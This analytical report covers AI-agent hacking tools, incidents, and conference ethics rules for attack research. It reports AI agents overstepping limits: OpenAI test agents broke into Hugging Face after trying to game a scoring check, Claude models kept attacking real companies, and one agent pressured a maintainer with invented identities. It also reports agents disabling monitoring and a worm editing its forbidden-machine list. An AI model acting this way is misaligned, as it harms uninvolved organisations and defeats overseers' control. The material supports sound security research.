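Artex also attracted blame without evidence. The FBI's alert came out during a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority. Stanton (2026) noted in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not connected any of the failures with Artex, and that several had ordinary technical causes.

On 8 October the developer said this misuse ran "entirely counter to my original intent", stopped updating the public version and took the code off GitHub. But for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing the tool, and the FBI mentioned modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition.

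Researchers can count some installations because many users leave the control panel open to the internet. By early November they had found more than 1,600. A later count, using records from 1 June to 24 November, found 8,427, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. News of the attacks and the withdrawal may have publicized the tool, which would fit Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression. But the developer withdrew the code in the same week that the South Korean attacks made Artex famous, so the effect of the withdrawal can't be separated from the effect of the attacks.

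Not all of these installations are criminal. ThreatRoundup notes that researchers and authorised testers also run Artex, and the headlines gave them a reason to install it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that at least a tenth of some 1,400 installations, or about 140, were running alongside other malicious tools. That is a more cautious guide to criminal use than the total. The headline is misleading, because the total counts running installations that people had left exposed, not leaked copies of the program.

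How much Artex added to what these attackers could already do is less certain. According to the FBI, it lets people with little technical skill run several complex attacks at once. Amazon's investigators similarly found small groups running simultaneous campaigns on a scale they could not have managed before. But people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. According to RYT9's Thai-language report *นักพัฒนาจีนปิดฉากโอเพนซอร์ส ARTEX หลังถูกโยงใช้เจาะระบบธนาคารเกาหลีใต้*, the security company CrowdStrike found that the South Korean suspect had combined Artex with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. He might have broken into some of the banks with Claude Code alone.

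Most attackers who used Artex connected it to cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. The FBI thought they liked the models' balance of ability and price, and that the models did not refuse requests presented as penetration testing. Amazon found groups that stole access to AI models and used it to search for more passwords. Guan and colleagues had worried about a worm that would run on stolen processors. These groups saved money in much the same way by stealing access to model accounts, which is much easier than installing a model on a captured machine.

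Like Cochise, Artex is a free harness that users can connect to newer models. But it is a tool rather than a demonstration, and no investigator appears to have traced it to a research paper. Its record is therefore strong evidence against releasing a complete, convenient harness to everyone, but much weaker evidence about publishing success rates or a general design.

### A general-purpose agent in Thailand's finance ministry

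Attackers do not always need an agent built for attacking. In July 2026 Hunt.io, a company that tracks criminals' servers, and the security researcher Bob Diachenko found a server an attacker had left open to the internet. It held 585 files, including stolen passwords, malware and the logs of an AI agent that had been working inside Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Hunt.io and Diachenko informed the Thai authorities on 15 July and waited seven days before publishing *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026).

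The agent was Hermes, a general-purpose assistant that the AI company Nous Research had released as open source in February. By July, more than 140,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it. The attackers had switched on a standard setting that lets it run commands without asking for approval. Happe and colleagues point out that approval steps protect well-meaning users from accidents but can't stop a criminal, who can approve every step.

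The logs show that the agent explored the ministry's machines, searched its files and looked for ways to raise its privileges, but not how the attackers first got in. Hunt.io found no sign that the attackers had copied data out of the network. The ministry had not acknowledged the incident and did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*.

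Hunt.io described the attack as "largely driven" by Hermes, which may be right but goes further than the evidence. Hunt.io described only five log files of the agent's work, all of them about exploring the network and assessing its weaknesses. There were also many scripts tailored to the ministry's systems, which a person could have written and run. Happe and colleagues cite the case as one in which a harness was used to hack the ministry autonomously, but the logs don't show that much autonomy.

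No published attack demonstration is known to have played a part. If researchers had never released a harness for attacking networks, these attackers would still have had Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and it would be unreasonable to ask the makers of all such agents to keep their work secret. But a good attack harness would have saved the attackers work, because they had to supply much of what one might have provided, including exploits and custom scripts.

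Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another attacker who had connected Hermes to a DeepSeek model. The agent had started a file server in its own home directory, which let the researchers read its logs and settings.

This kind of luck has shaped all the evidence. Researchers learned about both Hermes attacks from exposed servers, and Trend Micro used another exposed server to reconstruct an AI-assisted campaign that compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Attackers who secure their servers rarely leave such a complete record. The known cases therefore probably make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than they are, and may leave out skilled groups that study research papers closely.

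### Attackers who supplied their own agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on organisations. The group tried to break into about 30 targets and succeeded with a few. Claude did most of the work, but people chose the targets and intervened at a few important decisions. The group had built its own harness, which relied mainly on ordinary open-source security tools.

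Anthropic could see the group's conversations with Claude, so it had unusually direct evidence of how the group divided the work. Outsiders had much less evidence, because Anthropic named none of the victims and published none of the technical traces that other companies would need to check its account. But it reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work, failures that a company advertising its model would have had little reason to invent.

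A research paper could have influenced the group's harness, but Anthropic did not report that one did. A well-funded state group hardly needed one, as Shevlane and Dafoe's argument would suggest. The group got more visible help from the public security tools, which had been available for years.

JadePuffer is a less impressive example. The security company Sysdig gave that name to an extortion campaign it disclosed on 1 July 2026. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, called the campaign the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out from beginning to end. This doesn't contradict ESET's claim that PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware, because PromptLock was a prototype and JadePuffer had a victim.

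Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of code that the attacker had sent. Much of it included plain-English explanations, which people seldom write in code they will use only once. When one login failed, the attacker sent a correct multi-step fix 31 seconds later. Both facts are good evidence that a model was writing the code and responding to the results.

They are weaker evidence that nobody was directing it. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or settings and did not know where the attacker had obtained the password for the main target, which a person may have supplied. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, her colleague at the security company Expel, thinks a human operator was still directing the model and looked distinctly unskilled.

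The extortion was badly designed. The agent encrypted 1,342 of the victim's records but never saved the key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered them. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's own documentation. The model may have chosen this address itself, but the address also belongs to a working account, and Sysdig could not rule out that the attacker controlled it. The agent's code claimed that somebody had already copied the victim's data, but Sysdig found no proof. The agent also deleted the victim's databases.

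Clark did not name any published attack harness or paper behind JadePuffer, and the individual techniques were old. In August the security company ZeroFox reported that it had not yet seen anyone selling a complete kit for attacks by AI agents, and that the code such agents produced was still unreliable. Artex had only recently become available for free, so people who wanted such a kit would soon not need to buy one.

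### What the papers themselves contributed

None of these investigations traced an attack to a research paper. That is mildly reassuring, but a paper could have helped an attacker without investigators noticing. They might recognise copied code, but they would find no trace if the attacker had only taken a design idea from a paper or learned from it that an attack was feasible.

In November 2026, Britain's NCSC named six harnesses that it had seen attackers use or considered important, of which Artex was the most prominent. The list did not include the research prototypes Incalmo and Cochise, although both had been public since 2025. Attackers seem to prefer finished products with control panels to researchers' prototypes, which gives some support to Happe and Cito's argument that criminals prefer ready-made tools. However, the list is short, and a harness could have borrowed from academic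 work without its users knowing.

The effect of withholding a harness is also hard to estimate, because an attacker without Artex could have tried another of the six, adapted Hermes or built something around Claude Code. These substitutes require different levels of skill. The Chinese state group would probably have lost little time, while a low-skilled attacker who wanted to attack dozens of companies at once might have given up or succeeded less often. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" is therefore the right place to look for harm from a release, and the FBI's remark about people with little technical expertise suggests that Artex reached attackers in that zone.

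### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The most general evidence about attackers comes from the NCSC's November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses or the agents' tools, but Martin reports that it also said the harnesses provided "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent because a harness can be useful without a new attack if it searches more thoroughly than a person would, learns from failures immediately and costs little to run against many targets.

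In an earlier forecast of the threat to 2027, NCSC expected most groups to repurpose commercial and open-source AI models, and by late 2026 they were doing so. The agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to free harnesses combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It did not try to separate the effect of the harnesses from that of the models.

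The timing only suggests a link to the release of Artex. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said on 3 November that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the agency reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements may be true if the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses, or the evidence may have changed in between.

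The agency said standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Critics of demonstrations can therefore argue that another demonstration of an agent breaking into an undefended network would not have changed its advice. By then researchers had been publishing such demonstrations for more than two years, and many organisations still had the weaknesses, much as Farmer had found after SATAN's release.

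Information about an attack can change a sensible decision even if the attack isn't new. Suppose securing a forgotten server would cost $20,000 and a break-in through it would cost $500,000. If the yearly chance of an attack is 2%, the expected loss is $10,000 and the owner may reasonably put off the repair for a year. If cheap agents raise that chance to 10%, the expected loss becomes $50,000 and the repair is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, described a similar problem when he blamed the growing danger on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on a large scale.

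This is a good reason to publish measurements of speed and cost under realistic conditions, but not to publish the harness. The server's owner needs to know how much a break-in costs, and only an attacker, a tester or another researcher needs the harness itself.

Happe and colleagues also argue that, because attackers and defenders have unequal resources, even a minor research improvement with no scientific novelty is alarming if it lowers the cost of an attack. On that view, a lack of novelty does not justify a release, since attackers in 2026 gained from old techniques that had become cheaper.

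In November, the harnesses were still easy to detect because they made so many attempts, though the FBI warned that they worked too fast for many defenders to keep up. The NCSC cautioned that future harnesses might be designed for stealth. Publishing a method for making agents harder to detect would therefore take away an advantage defenders rely on, which makes it more dangerous than another demonstration that agents can exploit old flaws. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no tools or instructions for hiding, and that omission looks wiser after the autumn of 2026 than it did in June.

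## Security tests that broke into real companies

In 2026 four AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. The developers were measuring how well their models could attack and had no plan to publish an attack on a real company, so the harm came from running the tests rather than from publishing the results. Researchers who build public demonstrations take much the same risk, because they also tell a capable model to break into a target.

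### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them on *ExploitGym*, the set of 898 real flaws, with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The agents should have had no internet access, but the test environment did not isolate them properly.

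Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but had not tampered with the public models it hosts. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used accounts on four other services and took over part of OpenAI's research computers.

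The attack on Hugging Face began as cheating. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had an improperly obtained answer but wrongly expected the scoring program to reject it unless it came from a genuine attack. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

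Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's account. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. They did not examine how far the intrusion had spread, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's repairs would help, and readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI's word for the last two.

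In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

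### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic had contacted two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

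In every case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a mistake in the test setup. Irregular, the outside evaluator that later tested GPT-6 Astra, had built all of the tests.

| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it treated signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from one company and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
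| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program that ran on 15 systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth in September |

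Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. At first it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as people intend), because the models had arguably been reasonable to believe what they were told. Anthropic then tested that explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence that the target was real was unambiguous.

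In September Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It conceded that Claude's statements about its beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what it believed. In its July post, Anthropic had also found some reassurance in the internal model's decision to stop. That decision may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most reruns.

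METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the period in question. Those terms are broader than the ones it had at OpenAI.

### Meta, Google and the British government

On 6 August, Meta said one of its models had broken into another company's service during a test by Irregular, again after a set-up error (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

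Google's incident happened earlier but became public later. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini models got into three companies' servers in May, also during a test by Irregular, and reportedly took no information. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. TechSpot wrote in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google "kept it quiet for months".

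Irregular ran the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the accidents in those tests show how one contractor's mistake can affect several developers. They are not independent evidence that every developer's precautions are poor. The Hugging Face break-in is different because it began in OpenAI's own test environment.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one simulated attack, with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Those were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

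AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them escaped from the test environment. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring caught it on 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

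AISI's rate was one run in 12 and Anthropic's was one in 23,500, but they come from very different conditions, so neither is much use for predicting the next accident. Even at the lower rate, 100,000 runs would produce about four break-ins, and large developers now run tests on that scale.

### How the Toronto laboratory compares

The Toronto group's worm stayed in its laboratory, probably in large part because the group expected the worm to try to spread and ran the controls that blocked the internet on computers it could not reach. Anthropic and Irregular assumed that their tests had no internet connection and did not check carefully enough. The Toronto group must have supplied the worm's material by hand, which is more work and less realistic than opening an internet connection, as AISI did, but seems worthwhile for most demonstrations.

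The same precautions may not contain every agent. The worm used a small model from 2025, whereas OpenAI's agents found zero-days during the July incident. The Toronto group also made mistakes, including the copy it forgot to stop, and might have been less lucky with a stronger model.

Clear instructions would help a little. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were part of the exercise, and AISI had not told its agents what they must not do online. Such instructions take little effort to write, so every tester should include them. But testers shouldn't rely on instructions alone, because the Toronto worm edited its list of forbidden machines when the list blocked it.

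An accident involving a worm is also harder to stop. AISI could stop its agents by shutting down its own machines, but a worm that had spread to other people's computers would keep running there. So a worm experiment needs stricter containment than an ordinary test, even if it uses a weaker model.

### Whether the accidents replaced the demonstrations

Some people will take these events as proof that staged demonstrations are no longer needed as warnings. Most published experiments had used undefended networks that the researchers designed. Hugging Face was a real company with its own security team, and it wrote afterwards that autonomous attack tools were "no longer theoretical". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Even after two years of published demonstrations, the attack surprised one of the outside investigators. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that investigator's personal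 view, published by Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning that might be the last.

The accidents did not end all suspicion of marketing. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrased Anthropic's disclosure as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." That suspicion is hard to sustain for the Hugging Face case, because the victim reported the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

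Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos accepted that the incidents were real but disagreed about what they meant. McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face break-in had more to do with poor containment than with a new kind of attacker, and that familiar security practice still decides the outcome. On that view, the accidents, like the demonstrations before them, mostly give defenders another reason to do what they should already have been doing.

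The accidents can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that careful, contained tests are needed. An accident shows that something can happen, but it's a poor way to learn how often it happens or what would prevent it. Anthropic warned that its first three incidents were not a controlled comparison. To get one, it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

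Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the original attacks. Its new live monitors reliably caught them. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Other developers can use that result, and getting it didn't require breaking into a company. Anthropic acknowledges that the simulation has a weakness, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

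Both readings are partly right, but about different experiments. After July 2026, another demonstration that a leading model can break into a network would add little as a warning. But the accidents all involved large closed models, so they didn't answer the Toronto group's question about small free ones. The accidents also aren't evidence that the group's warning was unnecessary at the time, because the group published it in June, before any of them became public.

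The need for tests also doesn't excuse careless ones. All the developers could truthfully say that somebody had to measure what their models could do, but the companies their agents attacked had not agreed to take part, and some learned of the attacks months later, if at all. Researchers considering a demonstration should therefore consider the damage an accident could cause as well as the help publishing could give attackers.

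### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

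OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. That is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, though the Hugging Face attack was larger than the other incidents. It is less persuasive as a defence, because OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in May supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable.

Bonta also cites other OpenAI publications, including its October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A company whose disclosures are quoted in a lawsuit may publish less next time. Google had already stayed silent for months, so a duty to report such incidents would be safer than relying on companies to disclose them voluntarily.

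### The EU's research exemption

In October the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It did so because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

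Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, and some argue that its exemption for research covers these tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, wording that naturally fits a pre-release security test. The case for exemption looks particularly strong for the OpenAI model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

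But the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were real. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which fits a planned trial much better than an accident. If the definition is read to exclude accidents, a developer whose agent reached real companies through bad containment could escape the Act, even though a deliberate test on those companies could fall under it. The Commission has good reason to resist such a perverse result.

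On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales.

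## What authors do about misuse, and the rules now proposed

California's lawsuit and the EU's questions concern tests that went wrong. Authors still mostly decide for themselves whether to publish a working attack agent, and Happe and Cito's 2026 audit of 54 papers is the fullest evidence of how they handle that choice. Most authors in the audit recognised that criminals could misuse their agents, but few did anything about it.

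### What 54 papers reported

Happe and Cito collected papers from 2023 to 2026 that each describe an agent for penetration testing. They found 35 through Scopus, a database of academic publications. The other 19 were preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. The pair found these by looking for work that cited either of two early papers in the field. The collection includes Incalmo, Cochise and two of the Illinois papers, but not ARTEMIS, Palisade's experiment or the Toronto worm.

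They scored each paper on 11 criteria, mostly as explicit, partial or absent. They drew the criteria from the 2026 rules of security conferences and from the Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research.

| What the authors reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Recognising that others could misuse the agent | 57% |
| Taking a concrete step against misuse | 15% |
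| Protecting the experiment itself, for example by isolating the test machines | 91% |
| Releasing code or prompts | About half |
| Withholding or restricting code for security reasons | 7% |
| Getting around a model's safeguards without telling its provider | 17% |
| Giving defenders any advice | 31% |
| Naming the preparation of defenders as a benefit | 15% |
| Finding a new vulnerability | One paper |

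Thirty-one papers recognised the danger of misuse, and eight took concrete steps against it. Almost all of them protected their own laboratories, but an isolated test network does not stop a stranger from downloading the agent and using it to attack a hospital.

About two in five papers released neither code nor prompts and gave no security reason for withholding them. The reason may have been caution, habit or commercial interest. Withholding the material meant the papers gave criminals little help, but it also made the results hard for sceptics to check.

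Only 15% of the papers named preparing defenders as a benefit, though this is the usual argument for publishing attack demonstrations. The research may still prepare defenders, and some authors may have thought the benefit too obvious to mention. But only 31% of the papers offered defenders any advice, which is fewer than one would expect if the purpose were to prepare them.

Only one paper found a new vulnerability. The rest gave software makers nothing new to patch, so any benefit to defenders had to come from what those papers showed about the agents.

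In July 2026 Happe and colleagues described the field differently, writing that its main motivation is to prepare defenders. They cite the audit for this under an earlier title, *Ethics Statements in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Agent Research*. The 15% comes from a later version, *Recognition Without Mitigation*, which Happe and Cito were still working on in August. In an earlier round of coding, only 12 of the 54 papers (22%) explicitly described any benefit that a reader could weigh against the harm, which doesn't support the July claim either. The later count is the better guide to what authors write, though no such count can establish why they did the work.

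The two rounds also show how much the percentages depend on the coding. Explicit recognition of misuse was 39% in the earlier round and 57% in the later one, while concrete prevention was 7% and then 15%. Both rounds found a gap between recognising the danger and acting on it, but the exact figures are not reliable.

The audit was also limited to what authors wrote down, so a researcher who phoned a model provider but didn't report it would count as having done nothing. Happe and Cito call such gaps failures of reporting and don't accuse anyone of misconduct. Another limit is that they scored five of their own papers, though they identified these as theirs.

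Peer review does not seem to have made authors more careful. In the earlier coding, 58% of the preprints explicitly recognised that their work was dual-use, compared with 29% of the papers from Scopus. The share of papers that recognised this did not rise over time either. It was 55% in 2024, 24% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, though the 2024 figure covers only nine papers.

### Whom to warn about an agent

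One reason for the inaction may be that coordinated disclosure, the field's standard precaution, doesn't suit agents. Happe and colleagues call it "practically infeasible" for an agent, which has no single maker to warn. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can wait to publish it until most customers have the patch. But an agent has a general goal and a set of tools, so it could look for other flaws even if makers repaired every one it used in testing.

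Happe and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody can be sure what an agent will do, how much damage will follow or who will use it. Older security tools were usually uncertain in only one or two of these ways, and limits on the others compensated. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail, may find almost anything, but it only produces a list of failures. A network scanner can crash fragile equipment in a power plant, but few people can get close enough to run one there. Happe and colleagues know of no earlier attack tool that was uncertain in all three ways.

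Although there is no patch to wait for, an author whose agent depends on a commercial model can still warn the provider, which can try to block that kind of use. Happe and Cito want a common procedure for these warnings, so that providers can put safeguards in place before a new method becomes widely known. Such a procedure would be useful, although the safeguards also block honest testers and do not prevent misuse of open-weight models.

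Warning the makers of detection software would also be sensible. An author could give them records of the agent's behaviour a month or two before publication so that they could build alarms for it, much as the US Department of Energy's team did for SATAN. This works even if the agent runs on an open-weight model. The alarms might not recognise a modified agent, but defenders would at least have alarms for the original when it came out.

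Authors still have to report any specific flaws their agents find, but the number of reports can overwhelm the people who maintain the software. Happe and colleagues give the example of cURL, a free networking program used on billions of devices, which stopped paying rewards for flaw reports in early 2026 after AI-written ones overloaded its volunteers. Historically, about 15% of reports had been valid, but in 2025 the share fell to 5% while the number of reports hit a record. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones. That is better for cURL's users, but a research group with a capable agent can still create work much faster than a small project can handle it.

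### What the security conferences require

Security researchers compete to publish at four leading conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS. The organisers can therefore set conditions that authors will take seriously.

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), for the symposium held that August, set the most detailed conditions. Every paper needed an appendix of up to a page called "Ethical Considerations". Authors had to identify whom their research might affect and how the experiment and its publication might each harm each group. They had to list both the harms they had reduced and those they had not managed to reduce, and explain separately why they went ahead with the research and why they decided to publish it. The organisers could reject a paper with a missing or inadequate appendix before it reached the reviewers.

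USENIX also told authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. Authors could not justify an experiment just by citing similar earlier work, because once the results are known, the benefits of repeating it may no longer outweigh the harms. A strict reading of this guidance would make it hard to justify another demonstration that an agent can take over an undefended network.

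The Illinois group tested its agent on about 50 live websites. USENIX wanted authors who tested live services without the owners' consent to show that the test was necessary, consider other methods and state which risks remained. Under those requirements, the group would have had to explain more than it did in 2024.

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ethics discussions in security papers have often been thin because authors may not realise what their work could lead to. A compulsory page of analysis is a good remedy for that. But most authors in Happe and Cito's audit did realise what their work could lead to. They lacked a reason to act, and describing the danger on a separate page does not give them one.

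The Toronto paper shows what the page can look like when authors take it seriously. Guan and colleagues modelled their ethics statement on the USENIX rules. It names three groups with a stake in the work (the research team, the public and other researchers) and lists the team's precautions in detail. But it covers the negative effects of publication in a single sentence, which says that criminals could use the methods to create malware and cause damage. It does not explain which harms remain despite the precautions, which is what readers most need to know to judge the decision to publish.

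USENIX's rules on openness, by contrast, favour disclosure. For 2026, authors had to share their code and data when they submitted a paper, or explain why they could not. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* threatens immediate rejection, even of a paper already accepted, if authors do not make their material permanently public. USENIX allowed an exception for attack methods that criminals could use before defences are in place, but it accepted papers only on the condition that whatever the authors had submitted stayed public. A team therefore had no obvious way to let reviewers examine a dangerous agent in confidence.

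USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), issued in July for the 2027 symposium, largely fixes this problem. It lets authors submit code for confidential review and say which parts will stay private because of "adversarial risk". This would have suited the Illinois group well. Rohlf still could not have seen the agent's logs, but a reviewer with no stake in the result could have.

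The same document makes the ethics appendix optional, though "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper, and the organisers can still reject one on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established methods to need little discussion and wants serious effort to go into cases with new or substantial risks. That is a reasonable way to spend reviewers' time, but authors can now leave out the list of harms they have not reduced unless somebody asks for it. Happe and Cito had described the duty to provide that list as the only part of the 2026 rules that came close to asking for real precautions.

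The other conferences differ on what counts as evidence of good conduct. According to the audit, the 2026 IEEE symposium requires authors to report coordinated disclosure and any review by an ethics board, a university committee that approves research on people. ACM CCS tells authors that a board's approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, and refers them to the 2026 USENIX guidance. USENIX warned that such boards are not expected to understand computer security well. ACM CCS and USENIX seem right, because a committee used to reviewing surveys and medical studies is unlikely to know whether a harness would help a criminal.

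### How a typical paper would have fared

Of the 54 papers in the audit, 45 describe an agent that acts without human approval. The typical paper describes such an agent and tests it on isolated machines with known flaws. The 2026 USENIX rules would have required it to include the page on harms. In the earlier round of coding, only about a fifth of the papers explicitly analysed their negative effects, and four identified the harms that remained.

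The IEEE rules would have required the authors to report on ethics boards and disclosure. One paper mentioned a board's review, and three described coordinated disclosure. Happe and Cito present these figures as a failure to meet the new standards, but the disclosure figure is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because nearly all the papers used flaws that were already public. Most of the papers also came out before the rules did, so the audit provides a baseline for the field but can't show whether the rules work.

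No conference would have required the authors to keep their code private. Happe and Cito predict that authors will respond to a demand for a section by merely writing one, and that a paper could comply fully even if its authors gave a working agent to anyone who wanted it.

For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, including current and former conference officials. Interviewees complained that the rules are complicated, differ between conferences and change from year to year. IEEE updated its 2026 call after the first of that year's two submission rounds. Several interviewees warned that too many rules would provoke a backlash and lead authors to treat ethics as a formality, getting language models to write their ethics sections.

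That warning deserves some weight because Ben Stock, one of the study's four authors, helped to chair the 2026 USENIX symposium. USENIX had already made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, a change that caught many authors off guard. Hantke and colleagues report that more than 20% of papers in the first round were rejected, mainly because the section was missing. Organisers can therefore enforce a formal requirement, but the rejections don't show whether any of those authors then changed what they released. Hantke and colleagues recommend better ethics education and a body to coordinate policy across the conferences, and they have started a public wiki as a first step.

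Little of this research appears at the four conferences, which is a more basic problem. Of the audit's 35 peer-reviewed papers, only the one on PentestGPT was published at one of them. The others came out in journals and at smaller or more general conferences. USENIX also lets authors post a preprint during review, so the code may have been online for months by the time reviewers object to its release.

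### Proposals that go further

Happe and Cito's checklist includes most of what the conferences want. Happe and Cito also want authors to do two things they usually leave out, which are to consider what their agent will be able to do with future models, and to take specific measures against misuse and say which harms remain. Every measure on the list has a precedent. The Illinois group withheld its prompts, Singer and colleagues notified model providers, and other authors restricted access to their code.

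For a typical paper, this would mean choosing at least one precaution before publication. That modest demand may be too weak, because the checklist doesn't say how effective the precaution must be. An author could tick the box by notifying OpenAI about an agent that works equally well with a downloaded model, which wouldn't protect anyone.

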